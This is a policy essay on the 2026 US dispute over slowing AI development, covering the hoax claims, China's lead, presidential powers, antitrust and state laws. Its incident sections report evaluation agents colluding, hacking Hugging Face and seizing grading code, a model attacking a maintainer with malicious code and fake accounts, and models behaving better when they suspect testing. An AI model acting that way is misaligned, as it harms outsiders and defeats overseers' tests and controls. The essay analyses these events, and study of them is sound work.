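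The other explanation is that the truce was real and Amodei's call for a slowdown broke it. This fits Trump's behaviour better. He had banned Anthropic in February, said it was shaping up in April, considered it a possible threat in mid-June and found its chief executive "nice" within a week. Someone with a fixed hatred of the company would not have changed his mind so often. His attack also came two days after Amodei's essay.

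But a new quarrel alone does not explain why Trump spared Altman and Musk. The slowdown gave him a reason to be angry that week, and their history made Amodei the easiest target. Hegseth and Sacks were hostile in a more lasting way, and their complaints about Anthropic hardly changed all year.

Lutnick trusted Anthropic because it had done what the government asked, so the truce left little room for disagreement. Amodei could sign a cautious joint statement in July without much risk, but by September he was publicly leading a campaign for something the president strongly opposed, and no one had promised to tolerate that.

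### A safety order in June, a "hoax" in September

In June the government took a model away from the public because it might be dangerous, and three months later President Trump was calling AI danger a hoax. Anthropic's position also shifted, from telling officials in June that they were exaggerating a risk to asking them in September to take risks more seriously. It can defend this fairly easily, since one jailbreak can be minor even if the long-term danger is grave.

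The administration would probably answer that it had acted in June against a specific weakness that hackers or a foreign government could exploit. It would contrast this with Amodei's request that the whole industry slow down because machines might one day escape control. Its officials had already made most of this argument. A White House official told Axios in June that innovation was the "number one priority" but "our hands were tied". Trump said in his interview that "the good far outweighs the bad" and that the government would find the bad and stop it. Kessler preferred existing government tools to new regulation.

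This is a fair answer for the Fable order alone. The government feared what people might do with the model, which did not require believing in a machine takeover. But the administration's policy was not limited to one flaw. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release, so that the national security agencies could prepare their defences. That rule is based on how capable a model is, whether or not anyone has found a jailbreak.

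Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had predicted in April that other companies would have similar models within months, so the rule would soon apply to all the leading developers. The administration had therefore accepted that developers may have to delay their most capable models while safety work catches up. It delayed models one at a time, for a few weeks each, whereas Amodei wanted companies to slow down together for much longer.

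## The claims that AI danger is a hoax and that slowing down helps China

Trump refuses to slow AI development on the grounds that talk of AI escaping human control is a hoax and that an American slowdown would help China. In September he mostly asserted these claims, but his allies have argued for both in more detail.

### The theory that the panic was organised

According to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, David Sacks built the administration's original AI agenda on the premise that the overriding threat was China rather than catastrophic risk. Sacks attributes much of the fear of AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts called the September backlash a "psyop", a campaign to manipulate public opinion, and linked it to the election season and the growing competitive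 threat from open-source AI. Anthropic and OpenAI might gain if frightened politicians restricted these freely downloadable competitors. Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

Sacks also attributed the executives' sudden caution to fear of lawsuits. In a post on 13 September, reproduced by Garekar, he told AI companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic", because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. This is a shrewd point, but it is hard to reconcile with calling AI danger a hoax, because a company has little to fear from such lawsuits unless its products could help someone do great damage. Sacks had accepted that possibility in April, when he told people to take Anthropic's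 warning about Mythos seriously.

His case is strongest without the claim of secret coordination. Safety researchers get grants for studying danger, AI companies look powerful when they warn about their own products, and reporters get readers from alarming stories. Each group could exaggerate the danger for its own reasons, and the public would hear them agree even though nobody had arranged it.

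That may well explain some of the alarm. But the coverage of Sacks's remarks contains no evidence that anyone staged Coxon's resignation, and staff at competing companies supported his account under their own names. The other side also has financial and electoral interests. Basu reports that Sacks has endorsed a midterm campaign operation of more than $100 million, meant to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favour tougher regulation.

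### What Huang and Nadella object to

Jensen Huang made a more technical case in his All-In Summit interview, which the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported at length. He listed predictions he considered failures. One was that AI would replace radiologists within five years, but he said the world needs more radiologists than ever. Others were that AI would write 90% of code within six to twelve months and eliminate half of entry-level jobs within six to nine months, and that the language models GPT-2 and Llama 3 were too dangerous to release.

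This record is a good reason to distrust predictions that give confident dates. It is much weaker evidence about loss of control, since most of the predictions were about jobs. One of them was also more accurate than Huang allowed, and at worst early, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Huang was harshest about researchers who give a probability of human extinction, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had done. He said they had made the numbers up, and that it was irresponsible for people with scientific titles to frighten the public with them. He is right that nobody has measured such a probability. Amodei partly agrees. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. But a probability nobody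 has measured isn't necessarily small, and Huang went too far when he said all the scientific evidence pointed the other way.

Huang also played down recursive self-improvement, describing it as a collection of sensible engineering methods, such as having a model reflect on its attempts, rewarding it for success and training it on AI-generated data. In his account, a company can add what the model learns through small adjustments and later retrain the whole model on its accumulated experience. He thinks some people have turned the term into a weapon by suggesting that the process must spiral out of control. He said a company still has to evaluate and test a product before releasing it, whatever it does internally.

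Reports differ on how fully Huang endorsed Trump's position. Wallstreetcn reported that Huang said after the phone call that Trump could see through the hoax, while The Straits Times reported that he said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue. Huang also told his audience that the safety part of Amodei's essay deserved serious attention.

Like Sacks, Huang suspects that fear is good for sales. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said of cybersecurity at a Goldman Sachs conference the week before, according to Scribner. The same suspicion would apply to Nvidia's optimism, which could also be good for sales.

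Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's views give little support to the claim that AI danger is a hoax. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) describes him as supporting outside evaluators. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reports that he also backed deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, and thought AI was worth pursuing only if it helped humanity and stayed under human control. Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (2026) reports the same condition.

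Nadella's reservation was about who would be in charge. He wanted wider access to AI, businesses in control of their own data, and governance that extended beyond a few companies. Microsoft sells AI to businesses, so these principles suit it commercially. They are still a reasonable response to a plan that the leading developers would partly negotiate among themselves, and they are compatible with taking the danger seriously.

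### The break-in at Hugging Face

Huang relies on testing before release, but in the two best-documented incidents of 2026 the trouble happened during testing.

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, some of its agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members of METR, the evaluator Amodei favours, investigated with a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

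OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, which lasted several days. (Each agent was a running copy of one of two models, with its own task.) The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

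On 19 July, five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

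Sacks could object that METR and Redwood Research belong to the very network he distrusts. Both do work on AI safety, and METR may get more of this work if Amodei's plan succeeds. But the basic facts do not depend on them. OpenAI disclosed the break-in a month before METR published anything, although the news was embarrassing and exposed the company to lawsuits. (Wallstreetcn mentions that Nvidia has since acquired Hugging Face, which would make Huang the owner of the victim.)

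### The British test of Mythos 5

In the other incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that it had mistaken the target for part of an exercise. When the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often replied that attacking would be harmful, so ignorance of what counts as harm can't alone explain its failure.

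Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Training may have made them better behaved, or they may have behaved better because they suspected a test. The result is consistent with both explanations, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on tests.

The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the test does not show how often the model would do this with its normal protections. Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

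### From misbehaving agents to human extinction

These incidents refute the broadest version of Trump's claim, that "all other things bad" about AI are part of the hoax. Agents built by two leading companies attacked outsiders who had nothing to do with their tasks, though nobody had asked them to and their developers did not want it. In OpenAI's case, hundreds of agents worked together despite a design meant to keep them apart.

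The July incidents do not show that human extinction is likely. The agents had a petty goal, and people discovered and stopped them. Before such a failure could threaten humanity, AI systems would need to be far more capable, withstand determined efforts to shut them down, and pursue a goal that required killing people or would kill them if achieved. The incidents do provide evidence that agents sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them by means nobody approved, which is the first step toward such a threat. Even Amodei's extrapolation from the break-in, a botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, falls far short of extinction.

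Some security specialists would treat the incidents as failures of containment, which better security can fix. They are partly right, since better isolation would have helped in July. But the intruder was already inside, working on a task its developer had assigned, and future intruders will be more skilled.

To justify the word "hoax", Trump and Sacks would have to show that the people giving the warnings do not believe them or invented the evidence. Neither looks plausible now. The more modest claim that the danger is real but heavily exaggerated could still be true. It would gain support if several generations of much stronger models caused no similar incidents, including when nothing indicated that they were being tested.

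Amodei has to show less than Coxon or Hubinger. He needs evidence that these failures persist as models improve, that they become more damaging, and that extra time would help researchers fix them. The British results partly support the first claim. Those who expect extinction within a decade must also defend the remaining steps from these failures to extinction, which no experiment so far has come close to testing.

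### The argument about the lead

The China argument does not depend on AI danger being a hoax. If the United States can lose its lead, and China would keep building AI regardless of what American companies did, then an American slowdown would not make the world safer. A rival government that is not accountable to Americans would still build the dangerous systems.

Other Republicans made this case in more measured terms than Trump. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that a moratorium on AI development would make the US lose its competitive edge over China, and that companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but also that it was important to stay ahead. Qi (2026) quotes both in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

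The argument had already shaped policy. The White House, alarmed by Mythos, considered reviewing frontier models for 90 days before release in the spring. Basu reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in frontier AI and that the delay could slow American companies while China moved ahead.

Amodei agrees with much of this. In his essay he calls a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). He and Trump disagree about whether the United States can spare some of its lead for safety work.

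### How far ahead the United States is

The American advantage is clearest in computing power. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that the site has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

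This compares two buildings, so it does not mean China has 7% of America's computing power. But the reasons for the gap apply more widely. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. A chip shortage is hard to fix quickly, and export controls are meant to make it harder.

China is much closer in the quality of its models. The best models that anyone can download are now Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest publicly released American models. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. Qi also cites a JPMorgan analysis that named two Chinese models from the summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as close to the American frontier and much cheaper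 to run, though the bank still thought the United States led in capability.

White House spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that America's "technological and innovative lead" had widened since Trump took office, partly because the president listens to technology executives. Desai and the Global Times each had an obvious reason to choose a flattering measure. They may also be describing different things, because a country can fall further behind in data centres while its published models score nearly as well on tests as its rival's. A gap of a few percentage points on a test is hard to convert into months of lead, especially when the best models are all approaching full marks.

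Trump's figure of about a year is therefore plausible for the strongest unreleased systems but probably too high for the models people can use. In a slowdown, American companies might also lose customers before the country lost its technical lead, because the Chinese models are free to download.

### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and cuts its pace in half, while China continues at full speed. After 24 months, the United States has made 12 months' worth of progress and China 24, so China has caught up. American developers reach that point 12 months later than they would have at full speed. If they cut their pace to a quarter instead, China would catch up after 16 months, but the delay would still be 12 months.

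A country that slows down alone loses as much of its lead as the time it gains, however sharply it slows. Amodei wanted "an extra year or two". If Trump is right that the US leads by a year, one extra year would use up the whole lead and two would put China ahead. If the lead is six months, even one extra year would put China ahead.

This is a strong point for Trump, stronger than anything he said in September, but it assumes that China's pace does not depend on what Americans do. Chinese developers learn from American models by studying published work and, according to American accusations, by distillation. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy. China's pace also depends on its supply of chips.

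Amodei proposed to exploit this. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China, and to stop Chinese developers from getting around the ban through smuggling or remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted action against distillation. If these measures held China to half its current pace, American companies could slow to half of theirs without China gaining on them.

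It is not clear that limits on China's access to chips would remain effective. Smugglers adapt, Huawei is improving, and a better training method can partly make up for fewer chips. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Amodei told CBS News on 13 September that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

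A lead in AI is also an advantage only if the leader can control what it builds. An American system that escaped human control would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one, and they would face it sooner if the United States were ahead. The argument that slowing down helps China can hold even if AI danger is real, but it is much weaker if that danger is large and likely to come from whoever moves fastest.

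### How China and Europe answered

Chinese state media publicly criticized Amodei's essay, although Trump had written that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", and warned that leaving China out of global AI innovation would itself increase the risk of losing control of AI. China Daily said Amodei was trying "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Morales (2026), in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called his rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless".

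Two days after Trump's posts, Qi's article described the whole American debate as a sham in which both camps wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Sacks had expressed much the same suspicion about Amodei. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

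These reactions are evidence against Trump's suggestion that the campaign served Beijing, but they don't settle the question. Most of the anger was about chips and export controls. A Chinese official could be angry about those and still be privately pleased to see American companies hold back, and state media would be unlikely to admit it.

European governments also gave Amodei little support. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that they said halting AI was not an option. Amodei had not asked for a halt, but their response suggests that this distinction did little to reassure governments worried about falling behind.

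The legal scholar Peter Salib sees a deeper problem with the third step of Amodei's plan, the agreement with authoritarian governments. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Amodei wants China to agree to a slowdown while the United States keeps its lead, which to Beijing looks like an offer to stay behind voluntarily. Chip controls could help in bargaining only if Washington were willing to relax them in return for something, but Amodei presents them mainly as a way to stay ahead.

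China has its own reasons to want limits. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

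The essay is evidence against the view that the fear of AI is a partisan American invention, but it does not show that China would slow down. Amodei and Altman's companies are still developing AI even though both men have been just as frank about the danger.

### Trump and Xi on "joint guardrails"

Trump's diplomacy soon diverged from his posts. After he met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel suggests that both governments think such incidents could happen.

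The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reported both versions in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. The agreement Bessent described resembles the limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic had refused to drop from its Pentagon contract in February.

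None of this amounts to a slowdown. The leaders published no limit on AI capabilities or the pace of development and no way to check compliance, and an unwritten understanding about weapons is easy to abandon. But in September Trump had assumed that China would not restrain itself, and by November he was telling reporters that both countries needed some restraints.

For his China argument to succeed, Trump would have to show that a slowdown long enough to matter would use up the US lead even with tighter chip controls, that China would refuse any deal the United States could verify, and that falling behind would be worse than the risk of building too fast. His officials have offered some support for the first point and almost none for the other two. Amodei would have to show either that the lead is longer than the delay he wants or that outside pressure can slow China by a similar amount.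 If he can't, his plan depends on an agreement with Beijing, and he would have to explain what China would gain from it.

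## Whether a president is enough of a guardrail

Trump's claim that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president depends on the powers he already has. He called them "tremendous" on 14 September but did not say which ones. Some are formidable, and there is a serious case for relying on them instead of new laws.

### The case for existing powers

A president can act much faster than Congress. In June the government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn in a single day, with a letter that no court or legislature had to approve. Garekar points out that the government had to use export control law because the country has no AI safety law. A bipartisan House task force reported on AI in 2024, but two years later Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

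New rules could also protect the largest companies. Tests, audits and paperwork take up a bigger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's, and established companies can lobby for standards they already meet. Vice President JD Vance told reporters on 14 September that he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed "a little bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not explain what he thought the companies would gain. Sacks more specifically suspected Amodei of regulatory capture.

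AI laws can also go out of date quickly. If Congress had passed the disclosure rules Amodei asked for in 2025, he would have thought the law inadequate a year later. A president can replace an executive order in an afternoon, while most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### What each power covers

The president has most control over what the government buys. Trump used this power in February, when he ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. A president could also refuse to buy any model that had not passed safety tests, and developers would probably sell the tested version to everyone else. But he cannot use procurement law to stop private companies from doing business with each other, and he has little influence over a developer that can manage without federal contracts. In the one big test of this power in 2026, the Pentagon used it to try to remove two safety restrictions.

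Export controls proved more powerful, but the June order cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A company with reliable checks could obey the same order and keep serving Americans. The government could also disrupt training by barring a developer's foreign researchers from a model, but it could not use export law to dictate how fast the remaining American staff work.

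The Defense Production Act is the emergency power Trump's officials have threatened to use on Anthropic. It lets them demand information as well as supplies. President Biden relied on it in his 2023 order on AI, which made developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. Trump revoked that order when he returned to office and did not issue a fuller one of his own for more than 16 months, according to Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Congress wrote the Act mainly to increase industrial production, so a president who used it to hold back a finished model could expect a lawsuit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions, but only against a threat that comes largely from abroad.

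Criminal law mostly applies after someone has done harm. In June Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers or steal data, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm. A hacker who used Claude to rob a bank would be an obvious target. The break-in at Hugging Face is a much harder case, because computer crime laws generally require a person who meant to break in, and nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack. California brought a civil suit against OpenAI over the break-in.

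### Who has to test a model before release?

None of these powers, as Trump has used them, requires a developer to test a model for safety before releasing it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Trump issued on 2 June, comes closest. It created a voluntary review in which developers may give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes that the order expressly authorises no compulsory licence or approval.

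The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing models before release, under voluntary agreements dating from the Biden administration. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list does not include loss of control, the danger at the centre of the September dispute.

Forlini (2026) reported that the White House discussed the details of the new review with several technology companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish them. Outsiders therefore do not know which models the review covers or which partners get early access. According to Fortune (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, through a process that may be classified.

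Taking part may be close to compulsory in practice. Mondaq suggests that developers who refuse could face national security scrutiny and reputational damage, and Anthropic's experience in June made that threat believable. Trump therefore has more influence over releases than the word "voluntary" implies. But a developer willing to take the risk can still refuse, and the public cannot find out what the tests involve or whether a model passed.

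### The case against relying on one person

A president can't stop a danger until someone finds it. In June the government acted quickly against Fable, but only because Amazon, a company with its own interests, had relayed a warning. With compulsory testing, someone would have to look for such weaknesses before the model was released.

The president also has to believe the warning. Trump could order every agency to treat loss of control as urgent, but he thinks the idea is a hoax, so his powers offer no protection while he holds that view. His successor may see it differently, and supporters who are happy for Trump to have this much discretion have to accept the next president having it too, even one who wants to shut down data centres.

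Companies cannot plan around a president's changing views. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed the narrower version, which disclaimed any power to require approval for new models. Ten days later his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released, which Anthropic could not have predicted from any published rule.

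A president can also use this discretion to punish critics. A federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements about the Pentagon dispute. Officials could abuse a safety law too, but a company could at least show a court that it had met the law's standard.

The other arguments for relying on existing powers are weaker than they look. Secret reviews can favour large companies just as published rules can, and Fortune reported in its headline on the August framework that the smaller AI labs "aren't happy". Congress could keep a law from becoming outdated by letting an agency update the tests, as it does for aircraft. A president's emergency powers would still be useful as a last resort against dangers those tests missed, but Trump is proposing to rely on them alone.

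### Why two companies can't simply agree to wait

Existing law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an antitrust law, covers agreements between competitors, and violating it can be a crime. Some of the "CRIMINAL" power Trump boasted of could therefore be used against companies for slowing down together.

Suppose two AI companies each have a million subscribers and plan to release a better model in January. Either company can legally decide on its own to wait until July, and the other may notice and do the same. But if they agree to wait, neither has to worry about losing customers to the other, and customers go without the better model for six months. If the improvement was worth $5 a month to each of the two million subscribers, the subscribers lose $60 million. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their loss, so the two companies could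 owe $180 million even if they thought the delay was responsible.

Good intentions might not protect AI companies in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would face less legal risk if they shared research or agreed on how to test models, since courts are more tolerant of common standards than of agreements to hold back products.

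The risk became real within a week of Amodei's essay, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 September. Their proposed class action accused the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies reached the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages and a court order for the companies to stop. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

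The complaint contains no internal documents, and public enthusiasm for an idea is not an agreement to carry it out. OpenAI's statements gave the plaintiffs stronger evidence. Two days after the essay, Altman said his company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the companies were agreeing on the pace of development, not just sharing information about safety.

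Sacks had answered on 13 September that he supported the companies' decision to be responsible if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He offered neither an antitrust waiver nor a government approval process. He is right that any company may slow down alone, but Amodei was asking about slowing down together, and for that the companies may well need permission.

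The administration was also unsympathetic when AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao, who think Washington lacks "real leadership" on AI, were just as suspicious of the companies' motives. An exemption would be much harder to abuse if it required officials to attend the companies' discussions and barred any talk of prices or customers.

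### What Vance and Congress said that week

Vance shared Trump's distrust of the companies but not his view that a president is enough of a guardrail. He said the administration was concerned about the risks and wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China. He thought Congress and the White House would ideally agree on any rules, so that "we actually are able to make it stick". That is a good argument for legislation, since the next president can't revoke a law alone. He also said he didn't think Americans should be "scared of anything", as Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*.

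House Speaker Mike Johnson took nearly the same position as Sacks. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said of the AI companies on 15 September, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Two days earlier, he had warned on CNN that an emergency session of Congress would mean losing the race to China. He wanted lawmakers to meet with AI executives instead and expected Trump to summon the executives too, according to MercoPress' *Trump rejects calls to regulate AI and targets Anthropic's CEO* (2026).

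Other Republicans disagreed with him. Anna Paulina Luna, a congresswoman from Florida, asked for a special session on AI. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, called for restrictions on the technology at an event in Washington where Bernie Sanders made the same demand.

The Democratic leaders were more alarmed, though the party had no common plan. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI cyberattacks on American infrastructure. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries wanted Congress to act immediately. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that some Democrats favoured tougher safety reviews or compulsory reporting of catastrophic risks, much weaker measures than the ban Sanders wanted.

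Several bipartisan bills already existed, and their sponsors used the alarm to promote them. Solender (2026) describes three in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*:

- Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote.
- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted developers of the most powerful systems to keep a "kill switch", so that people could always slow them down or turn them off.
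- Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, were promoting the Frontier Act, a comprehensive bill to regulate AI.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to filling the gap in the president's powers, because it would make evaluation the government's job. A kill switch would help in an emergency only if people noticed the problem in time and the AI system had not already copied itself elsewhere.

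None of them had much chance that autumn. The House had four working days left before its recess for the midterm elections, and Basu (2026) called agreement on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year" in *Washington's AI paralysis*. Many Democrats also expected to control at least one chamber from January and were prepared to wait. By the end of September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

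Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the most drastic bill later in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason magazine objected in a headline that this would criminalise existing AI. The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That is much closer to what Amodei wants, although lawmakers would have to decide how much help a human researcher may have from AI before the work counts as self-improvement.

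### State laws

Some developers already have legal duties that do not depend on the president's opinion of AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

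These laws partly address the worry that regulation protects big companies. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up would be exempt. But none of the three laws requires developers to pass a government test before releasing a model.

The administration wants federal rules to override state ones. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against a Colorado AI law, and that a bipartisan draft bill in June would have temporarily suspended some state laws. Companies fairly complain about having to follow 50 sets of rules. The usual remedy is a single national standard, but Trump wrote in September that AI needed no control except himself. If he overrode the state laws without a federal law to replace them, developers would have fewer duties than they have now.

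### What voters wanted

AI was a political problem for Trump before the midterms. Newsday reported that many voters worried about jobs and their children's education as well as data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures about data centres on ballots in 10 states on 3 November, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

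These were real votes, so they are better evidence of how strongly people felt than poll answers are. But opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are poor evidence of what voters thought about testing AI models.

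## The charge that Anthropic serves effective altruism

While Trump called fears of AI a hoax, some of his officials and allies blamed those fears on the effective altruism (EA) movement and described Amodei as one of its founders. Their charge combines facts about Anthropic's history, most of them easy to check, with a theory about why people fear AI.

### What effective altruists believe

The movement dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities, according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Effective altruists compare causes by how much good each dollar does. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026) reports in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that donors have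 used the charity evaluator GiveWell to direct $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. The same reasoning leads some effective altruists to more unusual causes, such as the welfare of farmed shrimp, because farms kill so many of them. Others in the movement, called longtermists, give great weight to people who have not been born yet. If 100 billion people could live in the future, cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million would count as much as saving 100,000 lives. Longtermists will therefore spend a lot to prevent a catastrophe even if they think it is unlikely.

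This is why parts of the movement were funding AI safety long before ChatGPT. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. EA grew steadily until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of the movement and promised to give away his fortune to protect humanity. He badly damaged the movement's reputation and is now serving 25 years in prison for stealing billions of dollars from customers.

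### The September campaign

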